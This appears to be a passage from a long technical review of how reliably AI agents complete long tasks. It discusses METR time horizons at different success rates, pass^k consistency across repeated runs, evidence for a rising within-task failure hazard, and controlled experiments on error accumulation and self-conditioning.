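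#### How much of the decline is real

Much of the decline in the ratio could come from how METR fits the curve. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. In his note for METR, Barry counted every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This almost doubled the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 to more than 2 hours and shortened its 50% horizon to 9 hours, raising the ratio from 0.10 to at least 0.22.

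At 99% reliability, a few failures on those easy, short tasks determine whether the horizon appears to have improved or got worse. Extending the curves from the published pairs of horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. Taken literally, these figures mean that the 99% horizon halved in a year in which the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. After Barry's change to the short tasks, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be roughly four minutes.

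Errors in the human times also lower the ratio for the strongest models, because they tend to shorten the 80% horizon and lengthen the 50% one. Barry's correction for this noise raises the ratio for Opus 4.6 to between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on the curve and on whether he includes METR's public tasks. The correction would raise earlier models' ratios too. If their 80% horizons are about 20% too short, as he tentatively suggests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio becomes 0.3. The ratio would then have fallen from about 0.3 to about 0.2, a much smaller drop than the published figures show.

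Barry also compared how well different curves predicted an agent's results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The best predictor was a log-logistic curve with the same slope, and so the same ratio of about 0.19, for every model. Most of the apparent differences in slope between models are therefore probably noise. Hamilton similarly found no correlation between a model's size and its shape parameter κ, although the hazard itself was clearly lower for larger models. But neither Barry nor Hamilton tested whether the slope changes gradually with release date, as the reliability-lag account predicts.

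Such a change could easily go unnoticed at 80%. Suppose METR's curve is correct and the 99% horizon takes twice as long to double as the 50% horizon. In a year in which the 50% horizon doubles 3.6 times, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, for example from 0.3 to 0.2. The uncertainty in each ratio is at least as large as this change, so the noise-corrected figures are compatible with either a substantial lag at 99% or no lag.

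### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, by Moss, also distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a randomly picked task of that length. An employer who hands over tasks without knowing how hard they are needs the marginal horizon.

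An invented example shows why the two differ. Suppose a third of the tasks at every length are easy for their length, a third average and a third hard. At its 50% horizon, an agent completes 90% of the easy tasks, 50% of the average ones and 10% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 50%, so the typical and marginal horizons are the same.

On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, the agent completes 80% of average tasks when they are a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. At that length it completes 97% of easy tasks, which leaves little room for further gains, but only 31% of hard ones, so its overall rate is 69%. It reaches 80% across all tasks only when they are about a ninth as long as its 50% horizon. The marginal 80% horizon in this example is therefore less than half the typical one.

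Moss found that difficulty varied much more in METR's data. A sizable share of the tasks were as hard for AI models as average tasks 22 times as long. As a result, his typical and marginal 80% horizons differed by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes. METR reported 15 minutes, which Moss initially took for a typical horizon that greatly overstated what the model could do reliably.

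Kwa and Barry disputed this in the comments on the post. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, including the unusually hard ones, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. They therefore considered METR's figures closer to marginal horizons. For Opus 4.5, METR's figure of 42 minutes is between Moss's typical horizon of about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon of 5 minutes.

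Barry had built a similar model, also using the marginal definition, and his 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times METR had only guessed. If a guess is too low, the task looks unusually hard for its length, and Moss's model counts the error as variation in difficulty. Barry estimated that variation from timed tasks only. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not typical horizons but doubted they were marginal ones either. He thought estimates of marginal horizons from the public data would depend largely on the analyst's starting assumptions.

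This dispute is more about the level of the 80% horizon than its growth. If horizons grow exponentially, Moss's model predicts that the typical 80% horizon will reach one month in February 2029 and the marginal 80% horizon will reach it 20 months later, in October 2030, even though the two horizons differ by a factor of ten or more. However, his model assumes that ability changes by the same amount for all tasks and that the spread of difficulty stays the same. The ratio between its horizons therefore can't change over time, so the model can't be used to test whether reliability is falling behind.

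### The objection to a 50% bar

Marcus objects that employers can learn nothing about dependable work from the 50% horizon. Epoch AI estimates that requiring high reliability shortens a one-hour horizon by more than a factor of ten. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, requiring 93% success instead of 50% is enough to shorten the horizon tenfold.

Marcus also disputes the claim that Claude Mythos Preview "broke" METR's chart in May 2026 by completing nearly everything in the suite. He argues that it did so only at the 50% success level, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. The numbers support him, since Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, it was a little over three hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. METR could therefore have tracked progress at 80%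 for longer than at 50%, if it had enough accurately timed tasks lasting a few hours.

Marcus grants that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape as its 50% chart. If the ratio between the 99% and 50% horizons stays constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given task length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. The lag is 6.1 doublings with a constant hazard, 6.6 on a log-logistic curve with β = 1, and 8.7 on a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 22 to 31 months. If an agent completes one-week tasks half the time in November 2026, its successors would reach a 99% success rate on them between late 2028 and mid-2029.

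This reply depends on the ratio staying constant at 99%, which nobody has measured. It also fails if some errors are unrelated to task length and don't become rarer with new models. One of Barry's curves for METR includes a 0.5% chance of failure on every task, however short, loosely based on how often people fail trivial tasks. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon and β = 1, that chance of failure would cut the 99% horizon from about 10 minutes to 5 and leave no 99.9% horizon.

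## Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose two agents each have a 50% success rate on a suite of tasks. The first has an even chance on every task, while the second always completes the same half of the tasks and never the other half. If each agent attempts every task twice, the first succeeds both times on 25% of the tasks and the second on 50%. With four attempts, the first succeeds every time on 6% of the tasks and the second on 50%.

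The first agent is unreliable, while the second has a fixed limit to what it can do. A user who can recognise a good result can simply retry the first agent, since it succeeds at least once in four attempts on 94% of the tasks. Retrying doesn't help with the second agent, but a user who has learned which tasks it can do can confidently give it those. To improve the agents, developers would have to remove chance errors from the first and give the second abilities it lacks. Evaluators have to run each task more than once to tell the two agents apart.

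### Success in every run

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with a benchmark for customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight, and the agent has to carry out the request under the company's rules. A program then checks the company's database against the only correct outcome and looks for the required information in the agent's replies.

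If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 6 successes in 8 runs, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

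GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 tests, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight runs, was below 25%. Yao and colleagues concluded that such agents were too inconsistent for real customers. If the agent had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Yao and colleagues set the randomness of the agent's output to zero but let the simulated customer's wording vary, so some of the variation between runs came from the customer.

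*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) repeats the exercise with current models on 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs. It completed 44 tasks every time, failed 77 every time, and had mixed results on the other 386. On this benchmark, it resembled the first agent in the opening example much more than the second.

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, with 58%, but second on pass^20, with 47% of tasks completed in all 20 runs. Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, the highest share of any model, but only 18% in all 20. Single-run rankings can therefore mislead buyers who need an agent to succeed every time.

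*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the single-run success rate and reliability by the share of tasks completed in every run. Reliability measured this way depends partly on capability, because an agent that can do more tasks will usually complete more of them every time. *SEATauBench* (2026) adjusts for this by dividing pass^k by the single-run rate, so a perfectly consistent agent scores 1 however many tasks it fails. Over 20 runs of the business tasks, this ratio is 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.80 for GPT-6 Astra.

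Those two figures are evidence against a simple version of the reliability-lag account, in which agents succeed on more tasks without becoming more consistent. Pass^20 rose from 12% for GPT-5.2 to 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for GPT-6 Astra, while the single-run rate rose only from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 58% for GPT-6 Astra. But all three are OpenAI models tested on one benchmark, and at least one recent model, Kimi K3, is still very inconsistent.

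Researchers at Princeton found that, in every model they tested, there was a substantial gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the rate of succeeding in all k (pass^k). From run to run, the agents chose similar kinds of action but took them in a different order and used very different amounts of computing. Their stated confidence had come to match their average accuracy more closely, but they had hardly improved at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Users need to know where a fixed limit lies to work around it, and so far they can't rely on the agents' confidence to find it.

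### How often METR's runs agree

τ-bench tasks take only minutes, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that the benchmark's designers did not study how consistency changes with length. METR's repeated runs cover a much wider range of task lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of runs of the same task by the same agent, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if all runs had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the agent and the task's length.

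The expected figure is already high because many tasks are far shorter or longer than an agent's horizon. Six independent runs are unanimous only 3% of the time when each has a 50% chance of success, but 94% of the time when each has a 99% chance. The runs in the data agree even more often than expected, which means that an agent's chance of success depends on much more than a task's length. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and others are unusually easy or hard for one particular agent.

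Near its horizon, an agent is therefore usually a mixture of the two agents in the opening example. GPT-5, for instance, succeeded in every run on about a third of such tasks and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its pass^4 would be about 35%, closer to the second agent's 50% than to the first agent's 6%.

Extra runs of one task also provide less information than the same number of runs on new tasks. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, for example, eight runs would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by giving less weight to sets with many runs. METR can therefore make its horizons more precise mainly by adding tasks, which is much more expensive than repeating existing ones.

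An agent can succeed on every run in a small set and still be unreliable. One that fails 31% of the time has a 5% chance of eight successes in a row, and one that fails nearly 14% of the time has about the same chance of 20 in a row. Sets of this size can distinguish an even chance of success on each run from a fixed limit on what the agent can do, but they cannot show whether it is reliable enough for work that has to be right 99 times in 100.

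### Four successes in four runs

Requiring several successes in a row also shortens the time horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's runs to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1.

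If tasks of the same length were all equally hard for an agent, it would need an 84% success rate per run to succeed in all four runs half the time. On success curves of typical steepness, that means tasks five to seven times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the agent instead completed each task either always or never, requiring four successes would not shorten the horizon at all. The measured factor lies between these extremes, so agents fail at their horizon partly because they are inconsistent and partly because they cannot do some of the tasks.

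A factor of 2.3 to 2.4 is about one and a quarter doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would succeed at tasks of any given length in four runs out of four about four and a half months after they succeed in one run out of two. This delay is modest if the factor stays constant. Merlet Echavarría calls the difference a reliability gap, but an average over models of different ages does not show whether the gap is widening.

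### What a second run reveals about the hazard

Zhao uses repeated runs to ask whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task. The falling hazard in Hamilton's fits does not answer this question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce it.

Zhao proves more generally that a typical METR success curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within every task, provided that the spread of difficulty between tasks is suitably different in each case. In one simulation, he gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty. Fitting Hamilton's formula to the results gave a shape parameter of 0.53, which would normally suggest a strongly falling hazard.

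Running the same task twice shows whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice exposes the agent to the same total risk as completing a two-hour task once, so the chance of succeeding in both one-hour runs should equal the chance of succeeding in the two-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run. If the hazard falls, they are riskier.

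In symbols, let an agent's probability of completing a task of length t be

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^a).

Z is how hard the task is for its length and varies from task to task, while s sets the time scale. The exponent a describes the hazard within a task, which falls if a is below 1, stays constant if a is 1 and rises if a is above 1. The probability of two successes is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^a) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/a) × t/s)^a).

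This is the probability of a single success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/a) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/a) × t),

where S is the single-run success curve. On a logarithmic axis, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted to the left by 1/a doublings of task length. The shift is exactly one doubling for a constant hazard, more for a falling hazard and less for a rising one.

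The table applies this to an agent with a one-hour horizon and a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8. All four rows use the same single-run curve.

| Hazard within each task | a | Two successes on one-hour tasks | Task length with the same single-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 43% | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| None up to some point, then certain failure | Infinite | 50% | 1 hour |

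More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. The single-run curve can decline gradually either because chance failures accumulate or because some tasks are harder than others. If the runs agree, chance plays little part, so each task must have its own steep curve, with near-certain success up to some length and near-certain failure beyond it. That requires a hazard that is low at first and high later.

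In this model, the single-run curve does set a lower limit on a, which cannot be smaller than β. If β is above 1, that is, if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard has to rise. At METR's usual ratio of about a fifth, the hazard could rise, fall or stay constant.

Zhao also shows that the direction of the test does not depend on the exact formula for the hazard. If the average hazard since the start of a task never increases as the task goes on, the shift must be at least one doubling at every length. A reliably smaller shift is therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard, if his other assumptions hold.

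### The shift in METR's data

Zhao used METR's two public sets of results to estimate the shift. They contain about 41,600 runs on the 170 tasks of TH1.0 and 24,000 runs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. For each agent, he included every task it had attempted at least twice, and he left out agents with fewer than 60 such tasks.

No agent showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. The 95% interval for the shift did not lie entirely above one doubling in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence. He stresses that this does not rule out a falling hazard.

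The stronger finding concerns the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in his own fits. When he compared all pairs of runs, the interval lay entirely below one for all five leading models in TH1.0 and nine of ten in TH1.1, which points to a rising hazard. He then kept only pairs from different batches, because runs that start at about the same time may fail for a shared reason, such as an overloaded server. The intervals for all five models in TH1.0 were still below one, but in TH1.1 only five models had enough such pairs, and three of them had intervals below one.

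The table gives the shift in doublings for these comparisons across batches, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
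| GPT-5.3 Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

A shift of half a doubling corresponds to a = 2, which means the hazard grows in proportion to how far the agent has got through the task. Two hours into a task, the agent would be twice as likely to fail in the next minute as it was one hour in.

Such a hazard would change how much developers gain from reducing errors. Halving the hazard reverses the effect of requiring a second success, so it lengthens the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1/a). With a = 2, the horizon grows by only 41%, and developers would have to cut the hazard to a quarter to double it. Zhao's result suggests that errors have had to fall faster than horizons have grown. It does not itself predict slower growth, because horizons have been doubling every few months whatever the hazard's shape.

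In the same model, requiring four successes shortens the horizon by a factor of 4^(1/a), so Merlet Echavarría's averages correspond to shifts of 0.61 and 0.63. For the leading models, Zhao's median shifts are 0.39 in TH1.0 and 0.52 in TH1.1, which imply that requiring four successes would shorten their horizons by factors of only about 1.7 and 2.0. The leading models would then be more consistent than the average model, whereas a widening reliability gap would make them less consistent. Zhao declines to interpret this pattern, because it could depend on where METR's task lengths fall relative to each agent's horizon.

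### What could overturn the result

The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. The interval then lies below one for three of the five leading models in TH1.0 and for none of the ten in TH1.1. METR uses an expert's value for the 29% of TH1.1 tasks whose human times are missing or unusable.

Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also change. Across the TH1.1 models Zhao could analyse, the median shift was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only human-timed tasks and 0.98 with only tasks whose times were guessed. The figure for all tasks is lower than the figure for either subset, although the guessed-time figure covers fewer models. Zhao suggests the mixture of tasks and errors in the human times as possible causes, but cannot say which is responsible. The mixture changes with task length, since most of METR's longest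 tasks have guessed times.

Random errors in measured times would by themselves make the shift too large, hiding a rising hazard. If an expert's guess is instead a typical value around which the true times scatter, the errors leave the shift unchanged. Simple noise therefore does not explain the finding, but a difference in kind between short and long tasks could. In one of Zhao's examples, such a difference made a true shift of 0.5 appear as either 0.70 or 0.32, depending on how the tasks differed.

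Dependence between runs is a more direct threat because Zhao measures agreement between runs. If two runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, the estimated shift is too small and the hazard appears to rise. In another of his examples, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the estimated shift from 0.5 to 0.37.

Zhao found no sign that runs in the same batch agreed more often than runs in different batches. But his test would usually have missed a modest effect, since it detected an added correlation of 0.1 in at most 13% of his simulations. A much larger correlation, at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and 0.57 in TH1.0, would be needed to raise any leading model's estimate to one doubling. The test could not rule out a correlation that large for the leading models in TH1.0. Comparing runs from different batches removes the problem of correlation within a batch only if the batches are independent,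 and a fault that affects every run, such as a quirk of the evaluation software, would remain.

The choice of which tasks to repeat could also distort the estimate. The method requires the tasks it compares to have the same spread of difficulty at every length, and they would not if METR reran hard long tasks more often than hard short ones. In both of Zhao's examples of this problem, the shift moves upwards, away from a rising hazard, but he does not prove that it always would. The method also assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic. When he dropped that assumption, the intervals became so wide that almost nothing could be concluded from them.

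The two task suites share 155 tasks, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Zhao also examined many models and versions of the analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that some intervals fall below one by chance.

His paper is a single-author preprint from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He states that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematics, wrote the code and drafted the text, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The algebra that connects one run with two is short enough for any reader to check, so the claim that single-run curves cannot reveal a falling hazard is well supported. The claim that leading models have a rising hazard depends on the longer analysis and needs independent replication.

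Even if the estimates are right, a rising hazard has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, for example because early mistakes lead to later ones. Or two-hour tasks may be more than twice as hard for agents as one-hour tasks, with no deterioration during the work. Zhao's formula fits both equally. To read it as a description of what happens during a task, he has to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a complete one-hour task. Testing that assumption requires an experiment that varies the length of a task, for instance with nested versions of it, because METR's data never include the same task at two lengths.

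## Experiments that make the same task longer

Measuring the effect of length alone requires making the same task longer while keeping its steps equally hard. METR's suite can't be used for this because its long tasks are different from its short ones and probably have harder steps.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why agents fail more often on longer tasks. More stages create more chances for ordinary errors, individual decisions may be harder, and earlier work may make later work harder, for example by filling the model's input with old results. The paper proposes testing each stage in isolation and using those success rates to predict success on the whole task. If an agent completes each of ten stages 95% of the time in isolation, it should complete the whole task about 60% of the time if ordinary errors are the only problem. If it succeeds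 only 40% of the time, something else is also causing failures, although the gap doesn't show what.

The experimenter also has to set the task's length in advance, because a long run may result from errors rather than cause them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

### A running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task built from simple arithmetic. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, it is given one word and has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model is given all the knowledge it needs in the dictionary and the plan in the words, so it can fail only in execution.

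The experiment included Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

Larger models lasted many more turns, even though medium-sized ones already did the first turn almost perfectly. The gains from size did not appear to diminish, but Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes per model family and did not fit a formula.

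Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes were not counted again. A small, constant error rate therefore can't explain the decline.

### When a model sees its own errors

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model continues a pattern of mistakes in its history for the same reason it can learn from examples in its prompt, which is that it was trained to continue text.

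Model size helped with only one of these problems. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

Self-conditioning matters on tasks where an agent can recover from an error, such as a coding project in which it can undo a bad edit. On these tasks, one mistake makes the next more likely and a full recovery less likely. Self-conditioning can't make an agent fail sooner on a task that a single error ruins, because the agent has already failed by the time it sees an error of its own. For the same reason, it can't explain why Qwen3-32B makes its first mistake so early.

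Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of plausible continuation, and because the models' context no longer includes their reasoning from earlier turns.

Simpler remedies worked less well. Models that were only told to reason step by step were still more likely to make mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. Telling Gemma 3 to recheck earlier totals helped at first, but the extra text filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) sooner. Showing the model only the last few turns helped considerably, but this works only when the task doesn't require anything earlier.

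Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled over 100. The table gives the results for four leading models of 2025, with the error rate each length would imply if errors were independent.

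| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

By this calculation, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy on a single step, but by a factor of 18 in the length of task they can complete. A test of single steps would show almost no progress between them, which is the illusion that the paper's title refers to.

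### A cliff instead of a steady decline

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether errors are independent. Models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Each problem has one correct answer and can be any length. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 worked without tools, usually on 100 problems per length, though not every model did every task.

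All 19 of the curves they measured fell more sharply than the exponential decline that independent errors would cause. Accuracy stayed high on short problems and then collapsed around a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps depending on the model and task. Hou and colleagues describe this "accuracy cliff" with the formula

S = exp(−b × N × g^(N−1)),

where N is the number of steps, b is the error rate for a single step and g is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added step. If g is 1, errors are independent. The fitted values of g ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. The table shows an example with g = 1.01 and 50% accuracy at 100 steps.

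| Steps | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with g = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 92% |
| 50 | 71% | 81% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 2% |

Mixing easy and hard problems only flattens a curve, so it can't produce a cliff. The result therefore fits Zhao's evidence of a rising hazard within tasks, and it comes from an experiment that varied length directly. It also suggests that METR's success curves slope gently largely because they combine different tasks. In Hou and colleagues' curves, the width of the range over which accuracy fell from 80% to 20% was between 0.6 and 1.55 times the length at which accuracy was 50%. That ratio would be 2 if errors were independent, and it is about 5 on a typical METR curve.

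A sharper curve brings the horizons for higher success rates closer to the 50% horizon. In the example, the model reaches 80% accuracy at 52 steps, about half its 50% length, whereas METR's usual ratio is a fifth. An agent that does one narrow kind of work may therefore have a smaller reliability lag than METR's curves imply. As with Zhao's rising hazard, halving b less than doubles the 50% horizon, which grows from 100 steps to about 138 in the example, so developers would have to reduce g as well to double it.

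Hou and colleagues scored only complete answers, so their data do not show where the errors occurred. The AI model may have become less accurate towards the end of a long string, or been less accurate throughout because the string was long. Three other formulas fit the curves about as well as theirs, and typically put the cliff within 6% of the same length. Hou and colleagues also offer a model from statistical physics in which errors at different positions influence one another. They assume that this interference grows rapidly, and leave the real mechanism open. The cliffs came far too early for the AI models to have run out of context.

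Splitting the problem into pieces delayed the sharp drop in accuracy. On the quantum-mechanics task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% at about 80 steps when it solved the problem in one piece, 136 in two pieces and 155 in three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash made mistakes combining correct pieces in 18% of cases with two pieces and 24% with three. Dividing a long task therefore helps most when the agent can combine the parts reliably.

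### Which part of the work fails

A single success rate can hide several kinds of failure. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated three of them in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to number the record, say whether the code had appeared before and, if not, copy the code and add the numbers. Serval ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, through the task 20 times on each of two machines, with reasoning switched off.

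The model made no counting errors in 16,000 steps. On the first machine, it made mistakes in copying and adding on 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout, although the data do not rule out a modest rise. Only its recognition of repeated codes clearly got worse. The chance of a first error of this kind rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second, and the result was nearly the same on the other machine.

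The model did no worse in the second half at spotting codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. It missed 7 of 120 such repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The additional errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which could occur only late in the task, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. Those false alarms rose from 1 in about 3,900 chances to 39 in about 3,700. Later steps were harder because the model had more to remember, so lengthening a task can make it harder even when the instruction is the same at every step.

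Self-conditioning was probably not the whole cause either. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps before the model's first mistake of any kind, but this left only five late errors on each machine.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on both machines. Even useful text, a repeat of the rules before every step, led to a counter error in 6 of 8 runs. In all 8, the model made a mistake about repeated codes within 25 steps.

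Serval then tested whether the model could recover from an error. When he added 10 to the count in one of its earlier answers, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When he reminded it of the correct count before each later record, it returned to the correct count within two steps every time. In another test with the irrelevant text, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Neutral text of the same length as the reminders did not help. With a single reminder after the first error, the model kept the correct count to the end in only 4 of the 15 runs that he could analyse.

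These results suggest that a harness could prevent some long-task failures by storing important facts and restating them often. In Serval's tests, however, the reminders came from a program that always had the right count. An agent on a real project would need a trustworthy record of what it has done, and would often have to write that record itself.

### Ten models on tasks from minutes to hours

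*Beyond pass@1* covers more realistic work but lacks the control that makes the other experiments easy to interpret. Khanal, Tao and Zhou gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by the time a human would need, and ran each task three times with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total.

With the standard harness, average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than independent errors predict. They calculate the predicted rates by treating a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. A model with 76% success on short tasks should complete about 58% of medium tasks and 33% of long ones.

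The paper illustrates the claim with two models that did worse than the rule predicts, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. The table applies the same rule to all ten models and averages the predictions. It counts a very long task as eight short ones, which continues the paper's doubling.

| Tasks | Human time | Average predicted | Average observed | Models above their prediction |
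|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 5 to 30 minutes | 62% | 60% | 4 of 10 |
| Long | 30 to 120 minutes | 46% | 51% | 8 of 10 |
| Very long | 2 hours or more | 29% | 52% | 10 of 10 |

The averages contradict the claim for all tasks beyond medium. The rule also favors the claim, because the groups differ by much more than a factor of two in human time. A prediction based on time would be even lower, and the models would exceed it by more.

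The figures also don't show that errors become rarer as work goes on, because each group contains different tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The models' partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Limits on steps and input text may also have cut off some long runs.

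In tests by Khanal and colleagues, the model GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. They present this as further evidence that errors build up, but an agent that fails at the first part has had little time to accumulate errors. The increase fits better with long tasks being harder from the start. A controlled experiment avoids confusing that difficulty with the effect of length.

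One of their comparisons holds the tasks fixed. The second harness let the agent write notes to itself and inserted them into every prompt. On long and very long tasks, the notes made six models perform worse and improved none. Serval's inserted text had a similar effect, though writing notes also uses up an agent's limited steps.

### From artificial tasks to agents' work

The artificial tasks are harder than real work in some ways. An agent with a programming tool could sum 2,000 numbers with a few lines of code and make no arithmetic errors. Real projects also often provide feedback, such as a failed test, that these experiments leave out.

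In other respects these experiments are too easy. Sinha and colleagues supply the plan, so their task doesn't test whether a model can plan well. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents on long tasks choosing a sub-plan that looks sensible but later blocks the whole task, when few ways to recover remain. Sinha and colleagues accept that progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

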